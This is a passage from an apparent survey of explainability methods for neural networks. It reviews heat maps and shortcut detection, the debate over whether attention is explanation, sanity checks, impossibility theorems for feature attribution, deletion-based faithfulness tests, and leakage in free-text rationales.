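Researchers call a cue like the letterhead a shortcut, or spurious cue, because it goes along with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Finding shortcuts is probably the best-known use of heat maps. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same source but got only 82% right on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles, and it was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, without increasing the total, the retrained network got 90% right on a more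 balanced test. A rationale modelled on human explanations would more likely have mentioned stethoscopes than faces or hairstyles.

Heat maps can reveal problems that people have overlooked. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two systems that recognised horses equally well. The neural network's heat maps covered the horse and rider, but those of the other system, an older kind of classifier, concentrated on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the widely used dataset had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

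But the neural network also used a shortcut. The software filled in the borders of pictures to make them square, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, which the network used as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes, and found it only after a program grouped similar maps together. Blue highlighted at the edge of a picture of the sky is harder to notice as a problem than a highlighted source tag.

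Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this weakness in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in training pictures. In one task, a network estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, and only the pictures of children before puberty carried a hospital tag. Other networks learned to rely on stripes or on a blurred background. The researchers applied four gradient-based methods, including plain and integrated gradients. The methods highlighted the tag for networks that relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it for networks that did not. None of them reliably revealed the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there.

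Detecting the shortcut is harder when an engineer doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged pictures, because the map has no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods don't reveal the problem in this case, though their figures are slightly more encouraging. On a scale where identical maps score 1, the maps of flawed and sound networks for untagged pictures scored between 0.32 and 0.42 with three of the methods, which is roughly what the researchers call weak similarity. So the shortcut did change the maps, but an engineer with only the flawed network has no sound one to compare it with, and two maps can differ for many reasons. When the researchers showed people gradient maps without warning them about shortcuts, the participants did not clearly reject the flawed networks.

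Other work is less pessimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports an experiment in which a network learned to associate a white square in the corner with automobiles. Its accuracy was 98.0% on a test with the square and 63.0% without it. On pictures with the square, the strongest point of the heat map was on the square 96% of the time for pixel-level scores and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM. Even on pictures without the square, Grad-CAM's strongest point was in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the pixel-level scores. Someone who didn't know about the square might well wonder why the heat map highlighted an empty corner. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so the two results don't conflict. The square also never moved, which made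 the shortcut very easy to find.

Many shortcuts do appear in different places in different images, so *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up scores by object rather than position. It divides each image into segments and records each segment's average score in a table, where a recurring cue stands out wherever it appears. This still requires a cue that people can see. Networks can determine a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, though clinicians generally can't say which features would allow it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) therefore compare a diagnostic network with two others, one trained to predict sex and one trained to make the same diagnosis from data balanced by sex. For each network, they rank the regions of the image by their typical score over the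 whole test set. If the first network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced network's, it may be using sex as a shortcut. This method doesn't require anyone to recognise a cue, but it produces a correlation between rankings and a list of suspicious regions rather than an explanation of a single diagnosis.

### Different models with the same scores

A list of scores can leave out how the inputs work together, even when every score is correct. For example, the letter-sorting model might have two inputs: *x*₁ is 1 if the patient is pregnant, and *x*₂ is 1 if the patient takes a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. One version of the model outputs *x*₁ · *x*₂, which is 1 only if both facts are true. Another outputs (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, so each fact adds half a point to the output whether or not the other is true.

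For a pregnant patient who is on the drug, the input is (1, 1), and we use (0, 0) as the baseline. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, *x*₁ and *x*₂ both rise steadily from 0 to 1. In the first version, the gradient for *x*₁ is *x*₂, which averages ½ along the line. In the second, the gradient is always ½. The same holds for *x*₂ by symmetry, so integrated gradients give every input ½ in both versions, and the heat maps are identical. But for a pregnant patient who does not take the drug, the first version outputs 0 and the second outputs ½.

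A third version, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂, treats either fact alone as sufficient, and it gets the same scores again.

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Score of each input | Output if only one input is 1 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ · *x*₂ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂ | 1 | ½ | 1 | −1 |

Plain gradients at (1, 1) do differ between the three, at 1, ½ and 0. But the 0 is another case of saturation, since neither input gets any credit even though the two together produced the whole output.

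A sentence separates the three models easily: the letter is urgent because both facts are true, or each fact makes it more urgent, or either would have been enough. So this is a real advantage of language, but it isn't one that only language has. The last column of the table is an interaction attribution, a score for the two inputs' joint effect. It compares the output with both inputs on to what each achieves alone:

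*f*(1, 1) − *f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 1) + *f*(0, 0)

A positive result means the inputs contribute more together than separately, and a negative one means they partly duplicate each other. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that integrated gradients don't address interactions. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extended the method to pairs of inputs and called the result Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. The second derivative for a pair of inputs measures how the gradient for one changes as the other changes. It is 1 everywhere for *x*₁ · *x*₂ and 0 everywhere for the average, so it distinguishes the two models.

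Scoring pairs and larger groups of tokens makes the explanation much longer. A text of 100 tokens has 100 single-token scores, 4,950 scores for pairs and 161,700 for groups of three, so a person or an algorithm has to choose which to show.

### Richer scores

Supporters of rationales say scores on words and pixels are too low-level to convey reasoning. Researchers who work on scores have mostly replied by scoring something larger or more specific than a single word or pixel.

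For text, the usual step is to score pairs. Sun compares the options using the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, which is to be checked against some evidence. Single-token scores might highlight "Rodney", "California" and "USA", which is little help. Scores for pairs of tokens might link "USA" in the claim to "California" in the evidence. Scores for pairs of spans (stretches of consecutive words) might link "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County", which lets a reader begin to follow the check.

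Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, tested whether the larger units are better explanations. They used BERT and BART, two fairly small transformers, to decide how two sentences relate and to check claims against evidence. They calculated scores from attention, integrated gradients and Shapley values, giving 12 combinations of model, task and technique. To score span pairs, an algorithm grouped strongly linked tokens into spans and averaged the scores of the token pairs inside each span pair.

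Two of their tests concerned faithfulness. One removes the highlighted tokens and checks whether the model's answer changes, as it should if those tokens mattered. Single tokens did best in 7 of the 12 combinations and token pairs in the other 5. The other test keeps only the highlighted tokens and checks whether the answer stays the same. Span pairs did best in 7 combinations and single tokens in 3, although on fact-checking both token pairs and span pairs had trouble beating randomly chosen tokens. The two tests probably favor different methods because spans include words that complete a phrase without affecting the answer. Keeping those words helps preserve the answer, but removing them does little to change it.

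Both kinds of pairs matched the words and links marked by human annotators better than single tokens did, and single tokens often matched them less well than a random selection. Span pairs also helped a second model most in predicting the first model's answers, ranking first in 9 of the 12 combinations and raising the second model's F1 score by up to 7.9 points. So the explanations that looked most like human reasoning did not best capture everything the model depended on. Sun and colleagues see this as a trade-off and suggest combining the formats.

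The faithfulness tests show whether the words in a pair mattered, but not whether the model combined them, which is what an interaction score is meant to measure. To compare the formats fairly, the researchers removed or kept the same number of distinct tokens for each, so they had to split the pairs into separate words.

Contrastive heat maps aim to explain why a model chose one answer over another, such as "husky" over "shih-tzu". Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that users often want to know this, while most maps address only why the model chose "husky". A simple way to build a contrastive map is to replace the class score in a gradient formula with the difference between two class scores. Evidence that supports both breeds equally, such as a wet nose, then cancels out, leaving the features that separate them, perhaps the blue eyes. Elisha and colleagues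 also distinguish questions about a single class from questions about a group, such as why the model classified the picture as a dog at all. To test a contrastive map, they black out the highlighted pixels in steps of 10% and track the gap between the two classes' probabilities.

A related option in Grad-CAM reverses the sign of the gradients to map the regions that count against an answer, such as the dog in a picture that the user wants the network to label "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing what those regions show would make the network more confident in that answer. Heat maps show contrast well, which is an important part of how people explain things, but they can't show why blue eyes should count in favour of a husky.

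Concept-level maps come closest to verbal explanations. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels regions of a picture with concepts such as "yellow beak". The system automatically collects candidate attributes for each class and uses a separate segmentation model to find them in the class's pictures. It then averages the classifier's internal activations for segments that show the concept and subtracts the average for segments that show other concepts, which gives a direction in the classifier's internal space that represents the concept. In a new picture, the system looks for places where the activations point in that direction and where a standard attribution method also finds relevance to the class. Finally, it blacks out the concept's region and uses the relative drop in the class's probability as the concept's weight. If the probability falls from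 0.8 to 0.2, for example, the weight is 0.75.

The user sees where the yellow beak is and how much it contributed, which is nearly an explanation in words. For now, the maps that locate concepts work only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, the method can rate concepts for a class as a whole but can't show where they are in a picture.

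The system may also miss cues that the classifier relies on. Its words come from outside the classifier, and it keeps a concept only if the concept appears often in the class's pictures and the retained concepts together cover the object well. A source tag in the corner of a horse photograph would probably never be kept. Elisha and colleagues hope that grounding explanations in sensible concepts will reduce the influence of spurious cues, but if the classifier relies on such a cue, the explanation ought to include it. Concept methods can expose shortcuts when people know what to test for. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, the only participants who rejected a flawed network had been warned about shortcuts and had a score for each concept, including the shortcut. Calculating scores was originally attractive for a different task, finding cues that no one would put into words.

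The tool *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids a fixed vocabulary by letting users group words as they like. It then scores each group by deleting groups from the text and observing how often the answer changes. It uses no gradients, so it also works with models whose internals are not public. In a small study, four experts compared explanations that people had made with the tool to those of two automatic methods, and preferred the human groupings 64% of the time.

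The paper's main example is a good test of how well scores can explain the answer to a question that takes several steps. GPT-4o-mini reads about a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare and a customer who loves steak but does not want raw meat. It correctly advises against the restaurant. Scoring whole sentences picks out the two relevant ones. A developer then separates phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", and the new scores are high for exactly the phrases that matter. The new scores also predict the effect of deleting words more accurately, with a fidelity score of 0.96 instead of 0.77. The developer concludes that the model reasoned correctly.

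But the text never mentions that steak tartare is raw. The developer knew that and used it to connect the two phrases. An interaction score could show that the phrases mattered jointly, and a contrastive score that they favoured "no" over "yes", but neither would include the fact that connects them or show that the model used it. A model that had merely learned to answer "no" whenever a restaurant has an "only dish" and a customer has something they "don't want" might produce much the same scores. The developer could detect such a model by changing the dish to grilled steak and checking whether the answer changed, but thinking of that test depends on having the missing fact in mind.

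## Are attention and gradient explanations true to the model?

Attention and gradient scores can't express a fact such as that steak tartare is raw. Even for the words and pixels they do cover, tests of their reliability since 2018 have been fairly discouraging. The best-known dispute is about attention.

### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied a simpler design than the transformer. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a list of numbers *hⱼ* for each position. A single attention layer gives each position a weight *wⱼ*, and the model computes its answer from the weighted sum:

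output = σ(θ · Σⱼ *wⱼ* *hⱼ*)

Here θ is a list of learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. This setting favours attention explanations in one respect, because the model uses attention to combine positions only once, just before it produces its output.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested models trained on film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts, news articles, hospital discharge notes, question answering and the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI. Its premise was that if attention weights faithfully explain an answer, they should roughly agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should produce different answers. Neither was consistently true.

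For the first test, they compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings of the words agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the BiLSTM, attention's average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 on some newsgroup posts to 0.47 on the notes of patients without diabetes, and was 0.37 on long film reviews. Its correlations with leave-one-out scores were about as low. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other than with attention.

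The correlations were much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, when a simpler component that handles each word separately replaced the BiLSTM. This suggests that the correlations were lower with the BiLSTM because its list of numbers at each position also holds information about the surrounding words. A large weight on a position therefore doesn't have to mean that the word there mattered.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words of a text 100 times and recorded how far the output moved. It often barely moved, even when one word had started with most of the weight. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the output within 0.01 of the original, or 0.05 for question answering. One negative film review had a large weight on "waste" and an output of 0.01, so the model was almost certain the review was negative.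 They found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that differed from the originals by nearly as much as the measure allows. The notes of diabetic patients were an exception. Different weights did change the output for these, probably because a few telltale words decided the answer.

Simple algebra shows how such different weights can give the same answer. Suppose positions 1 and 2 carry the same list of numbers, *h*. Their joint contribution to the sum is

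*w*₁*h* + *w*₂*h* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*h* = *w*₂*h* + *w*₁*h*

so the two weights can change places without affecting the output. If reading "waste of" leaves both positions with the same list, weights of 0.7 on "waste" and 0.1 on "of" can be swapped, and the brightest word on the heat map becomes "of".

Different attention weights can give the same output even when the words' lists of numbers differ. Multiplying by θ turns each list into one number, *sⱼ* = θ · *hⱼ*, and the output depends on the weights only through the weighted average Σⱼ *wⱼ* *sⱼ*. If three words have values of 4, 1 and −2, putting all the weight on the second word gives a weighted average of 1, and so does splitting the weight equally between the first and third. The long film reviews have 179 words on average, so there are usually a great many ways to reach the same weighted average.

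Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, got similar results with hospital records and added another test. They fitted a linear model that gives each word the same importance wherever it appears, then replaced the BiLSTM's attention weights with those values. The new weights could differ considerably from the learned ones, yet the predictions were nearly as accurate on most tasks and slightly more accurate on one. Without an attention layer, the BiLSTM did much worse. So the network needed some way to emphasise useful words, but the weights didn't have to be the ones it had learned.

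Jain and Wallace acknowledged limits to their study. They did not treat gradients as the truth about a model, and they accepted that irrelevant words might lower the correlations. They also accepted that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights their search had found, which became one of the main objections to their work.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but not the experiments with altered attention weights. They argued that attention offers *an* explanation of an answer rather than the only one, so finding a second set of weights doesn't discredit the first. They also objected that the weights can't vary freely, because the part of the model that computes them is trained together with everything else. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that part and altered them separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a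 trained model would produce such weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. They made all the attention weights equal and retrained the BiLSTM. On two news datasets this made almost no difference to performance, so they dropped those datasets, since weights that a model doesn't need can't explain much. They then trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without a deliberate search for different weights. For patients without diabetes it varied widely, which makes it less surprising that such a search could find very different weights.

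Next they built the kind of rival they had asked for. They trained a second BiLSTM, the adversary, to copy the first one's outputs while making its attention as different as possible:

loss = difference in outputs − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ puts more weight on making the adversary's attention differ from the original model's. On all four remaining datasets, "Attention is not not Explanation" found adversaries whose F1 scores were within a point of the original's and whose attention differed by at least 0.4, on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. But for a given change in the output, these adversaries could not change attention as much as the text-by-text search had.

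The last test used the BiLSTM's attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't improve another model's performance. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, own weights | Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
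|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77.5 | 70.6 | 40.4 | 69.9 | 75.3 | 50.3 |
| Anaemia | 93.8 | 89.9 | 87.3 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Short film reviews | 83.1 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 59.2 |
| Long film reviews | 90.2 | 87.9 | 86.3 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 70.0 |

The simple model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and except on anaemia it performed much worse with the adversary's weights than with the BiLSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter. It does, but only in the sense of which words matter for the task. A doctor's list of diabetes-related words would probably help the simple model too, yet it would reveal nothing about how the BiLSTM reached a particular answer. The adversaries don't clearly support either side, since two models with the same outputs may work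 differently, in which case their attention ought to differ. The swap in the algebra is a harder objection to answer, because it happens inside a single model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also wrote that their results should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the one true account of a prediction.

### Heat maps of untrained networks

Researchers in this dispute judged attention by comparing it with gradients, but gradients have problems of their own. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that, at a minimum, a heat map should change when the model does. They used a large network that recognises objects in photographs and smaller ones that recognise handwritten digits and clothing. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In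 the other they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing that helps with new pictures, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared its maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects by finding sharp changes in brightness, without a trained model. They used a network with one convolutional layer to show why the two can look alike. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neighbouring units are active. The same units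 are active throughout a flat area such as a clear sky, so the gradient there is uniform. The pattern of active units changes at an edge, so the edge shows up on the map even if the weights are random.

Integrated gradients had a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores almost at once, so the scores did depend on the model. But in a map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised much of the network. The formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline, so features of the picture remain in the map. Someone judging the map by eye might think it was a sensible explanation, even though the network no longer recognised anything.

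Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it describes them correctly. Plain gradients pass, but in the 2022 study of planted shortcuts they tended to highlight the hospital tag even for networks that did not use it. Failing may also be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Perhaps it failed the original test partly because many photographs have one prominent object, which almost any map will outline.

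### What the scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large family of methods, a positive score can be no better than a guess at whether more of that input would raise the output, although people often read it that way. These methods are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

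A model with one input shows the difficulty. Completeness then fixes the score at

score = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)

whatever the model does between the baseline *x*′ and the input *x*. Suppose a bank's model gives a probability of approval of 0.2 at the baseline income of zero and 0.6 at an applicant's income of €40,000. The score for income is 0.4. In one version of the model, the probability rises steadily and goes on rising after €40,000. In another, it climbs to 0.8 at €30,000 and then falls, passing 0.6 on the way down. A small pay rise helps the applicant in the first version and hurts in the second, but the score is 0.4 in both.

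The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary within some interval, with at least part of the baseline outside the range of changes the user cares about. Second, the family of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line segments further away, which ordinary neural networks can do. Then, for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both, because its output further from the input can be adjusted to give that score.

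Now suppose a user looks at the score and guesses which of two behaviours the model has, such as rising or falling. The sensitivity is the rate at which the user correctly detects one behaviour, and the specificity is the rate for the other, each measured on the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip does just as well, scoring 0.5 on both. The same holds for deciding whether the model is sensitive to an input at all, so a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores that input.

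These are worst cases, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared each method's scores with what happened when they varied one input at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is less worrying than it sounds, because the experiment tested single pixels but people read heat maps by region.

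The theorem does not apply to plain gradients when the changes are sufficiently small, because gradients measure the effect of such changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. This can take a lot of computation. In their example, detecting more than 90% of the cases where a model is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark, without false alarms, takes about 20,000 runs.

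Interactions between inputs cause a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, but that scores for groups of inputs can succeed. This supports the previous section's move to larger units, although the result depends on choosing the right groups.

### Deleting the highlighted words

The usual tests for text are deletion tests like those of Sun and colleagues. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures that many later studies use. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its answer for the full text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words:

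comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, meaning the answer's probability drops a lot when the highlighted words are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning it drops little when only those words are kept. Suppose the letter-sorting model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.90 for the Northgate letter about chest pain. The probability falls to 0.30 without the letterhead and to 0.85 with only the letterhead, so the letterhead has a good comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a good sufficiency of 0.05. If the probability is 0.88 without the words about chest pain and 0.35 with only those words, they have a poor comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a poor sufficiency of 0.55.

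The two measures can differ for legitimate reasons. For example, if the clinic's name also appears in a footer, deleting only the letterhead may leave the model's output unchanged even though the model relies on the name.

To test a full list of scores, DeYoung and colleagues deleted or kept the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. Gradients had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, while attention agreed better with human highlights on six. On e-SNLI, keeping the tokens with the most attention preserved the answer less well than keeping random tokens. The LIME method usually did best, but the test suits it unusually well because LIME also works by deleting words and observing the output.

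The main objection to these tests is that deletion produces text unlike anything the model was trained on. Keeping only the highlighted words of "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" might leave "gorgeous seductive", and the output could change because the phrase is odd rather than because evidence was lost. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts such a test as valid only if the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. Few existing models would meet this condition, so most researchers look for better comparisons.

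### Tests on language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each explanation with random words. They keep the top 20% of tokens and calculate how much of the model's original signal survives:

retention = (*s*(kept words) − *s*(empty text)) / (*s*(full text) − *s*(empty text))

For the film phrase, the model's score for "positive" is 0.78 with the full text, 0.72 with only "gorgeous seductive" and 0.50 with no text. The retention is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. Random words might retain as much, so the calculation is repeated with 50 random selections of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of these it beats, here 46 of 50, or 92%. A second version replaces the removed words with words from other texts, so the input keeps its normal length. In this version, the win rate for the same explanation drops to 68%.

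They applied this to attention and gradient scores for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%, so the highlighted words did worse than random ones. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients and four used attention. Gradients often gave their highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence and missed the adjectives. But half of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, hardly different from random. Gradients also had the best result in the study, a win rate of 97% for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, which was still 90% when the gaps were filled.

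Other results depended heavily on how the test was done. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86% with deletion and 43% when the gaps were filled. For GPT-2 on the same dataset, gradients had a win rate of 15% with one prompt wording and 69% with another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that methods differ in how large their scores are and how widely they spread them, which can also affect such tests. A faithfulness figure therefore means little without the method of alteration and a random comparison.

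Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that resemble human highlights are more faithful. For three models on e-SNLI, the correlation between win rate and agreement with human highlights was below 0.04, and the study had enough examples to detect all but small correlations. So a doctor who approves of a heat map because it marks "chest pain" has probably learned very little about whether the model used those words.

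The study averaged attention over all layers and heads (the parallel mixing steps within each layer), although a particular head might be more informative than the average. It left out integrated gradients for the larger models because the method needed too much memory.

### Changing attention inside the model

A more direct test is to change the attention and see how the model's output changes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls these interventions the gold standard for finding which components matter, though they take a lot of computation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention weights alone are not enough to establish what a model uses.

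Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether language models use punctuation and words such as "of" and "the" to keep track of earlier text. They added a constant to the match scores of these tokens before the softmax step, which raised the attention they received by 16–24%. This had no significant benefit for GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models, and it seemed to harm the larger one. OPT-1.3B did slightly better over short distances and slightly worse over long ones, so the net effect was about zero. If attention measured influence, the extra attention should have made a clear difference.

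Inserting extra commas between clauses did help several of the models. Dangal and Shakya's explanation for the difference is that a new comma gives the model another position in which to gather information, while extra attention only draws more heavily on positions whose contents may not be useful. In the earlier formula, a large weight *wⱼ* achieves little if the contribution *vⱼ* is unhelpful. The evidence is limited because the models were small, the Llama experiments had only two runs each, and the researchers confirmed the rise in attention only over a distance of five tokens. They also changed every head at once, so attention in some heads may still be a good guide.

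*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) damages a text by replacing or shuffling tokens, then restores the undamaged activity of one attention head at a time and measures how much the output recovers. Recovery was greatest for heads that tend to copy tokens, with correlations of 0.74 for replaced tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones. But a head's tendency to continue patterns from earlier in the text was usually the trait most strongly linked to how far its attention spread out after the damage. So the heads whose attention changes most may not be the ones that most affect the output.

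*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention patterns can distinguish a model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. Such patterns could be useful for flagging likely mistakes even if they did not explain any particular one.

Researchers now apply deletion tests to written reasoning as well. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) ranks the earlier parts of a chain of thought by their influence on a later part, removes up to 20% of them in that order, and measures how far the probability of the later part falls. Comparisons with random deletions matter here too. Basu and Chakraborty scored reasoning steps from ten large models in 120 settings, using both raw deletion scores and win rates against randomly chosen steps. The two measures disagreed on comprehensiveness in 44% of cases, nearly always because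 the raw score was good and the win rate was not. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering commonsense questions, the supposedly important steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19%.

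## Do free-text rationales report how the model decided?

A rationale can supply the fact that steak tartare is raw, which a heat map can't, but a model can write that fact down without having used it to decide. One reason for doubt is that early systems learned to explain from crowd workers' explanations, and researchers often scored the results by how closely they matched the workers' wording. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* objects that this scoring can favor explanations that don't support the model's own answer. Suppose the right answer is A and the model chooses B. An explanation that argues for A will usually be closer to the human one, so it will score higher than one that argues for B.

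Today's language models learn from much more than explanation datasets, but they still learn a lot from people's explanations. A model that imitates those explanations will tend to cite the chest pain as its reason for labeling a letter "urgent", even if it relied on the Northgate letterhead, as the letter-sorting model did.

Another reason is that choosing an answer and writing a reason for it are different tasks, even when one model does both. If the model has chosen an answer before it starts to explain, the explanation may be a justification made up afterwards, which researchers call post-hoc rationalisation. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, which is probably too strong, because a transformer writing an explanation can draw on the numbers it computed at earlier positions, including those that led to the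 answer. But it can usually write something convincing without them. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the explained decision may not be the one the model would have made if it hadn't been asked to explain.

### Rationales that give the answer away

A rationale can help an observer predict the model's answer by stating it, as "The answer is True" does, without explaining anything. This problem is called leakage, and it occurs when the observer can tell the answer from the rationale without seeing the question.

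Good explanations leak too. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* used T5, a fairly small language model, as the observer and estimated that human explanations leak about 97% of the time on e-SNLI and 85% on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. For example, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" probably leaks, because "not" suggests a contradiction. Discarding every leaking rationale would leave almost none, so the paper separates the effect of leakage from that of the rest of the content.

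For each example, let *a* be 1 if the observer predicts the model's output correctly from the input and the rationale, and 0 otherwise. Let *b* be the same for the input alone. The difference *a* − *b* is 1 if the rationale corrected the observer, −1 if it misled the observer, and 0 if it made no difference. The score, LAS, averages this difference separately for rationales that leak and those that don't, then gives the two averages equal weight:

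LAS = ½ × (average of *a* − *b* where the rationale leaks) + ½ × (average of *a* − *b* where it does not)

Suppose 90 of 100 rationales leak the answer. With them, the observer's correct predictions rise from 63 to 90, an average gain of 0.30. For the other ten, correct predictions fall from six to five, a loss of 0.10. The average gain over all 100 is 0.26, but LAS is only 0.10, because it weights the two groups equally and the non-leaking rationales did slight harm. One human explanation in CoS-E shows how a rationale can mislead. The question asks when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". The worker's explanation, "being able to use", repeats one of the wrong options, and it misled an observer who would otherwise have been right.

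The paper compared four ways of building an explainer. In the best one, a model wrote an explanation for every possible answer, and a second model compared the explanations and chose an answer. Its leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) was nearly as high as that of human explanations. This is odd if LAS is supposed to measure faithfulness, because most of the explanations were for answers the system rejected.

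Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, criticise LAS because it is undefined when every rationale leaks, and because the group that does not leak can be very small. They try to remove the leaking words' influence instead. First, they train a very simple model to predict the label from the rationale alone and use integrated gradients to find the words it relies on. A simple model can't follow an argument, so those words are likely to be the leak. Next, another model rewrites the marked words once for each possible label, while the correct label stays the same. Finally, they train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it towards predictions that work equally well on each, so it learns to ignore the marked words. The score is the average gain in the log probability of the label:

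score = average of [log *p*(label | question, rationale) − log *p*(label | question)]

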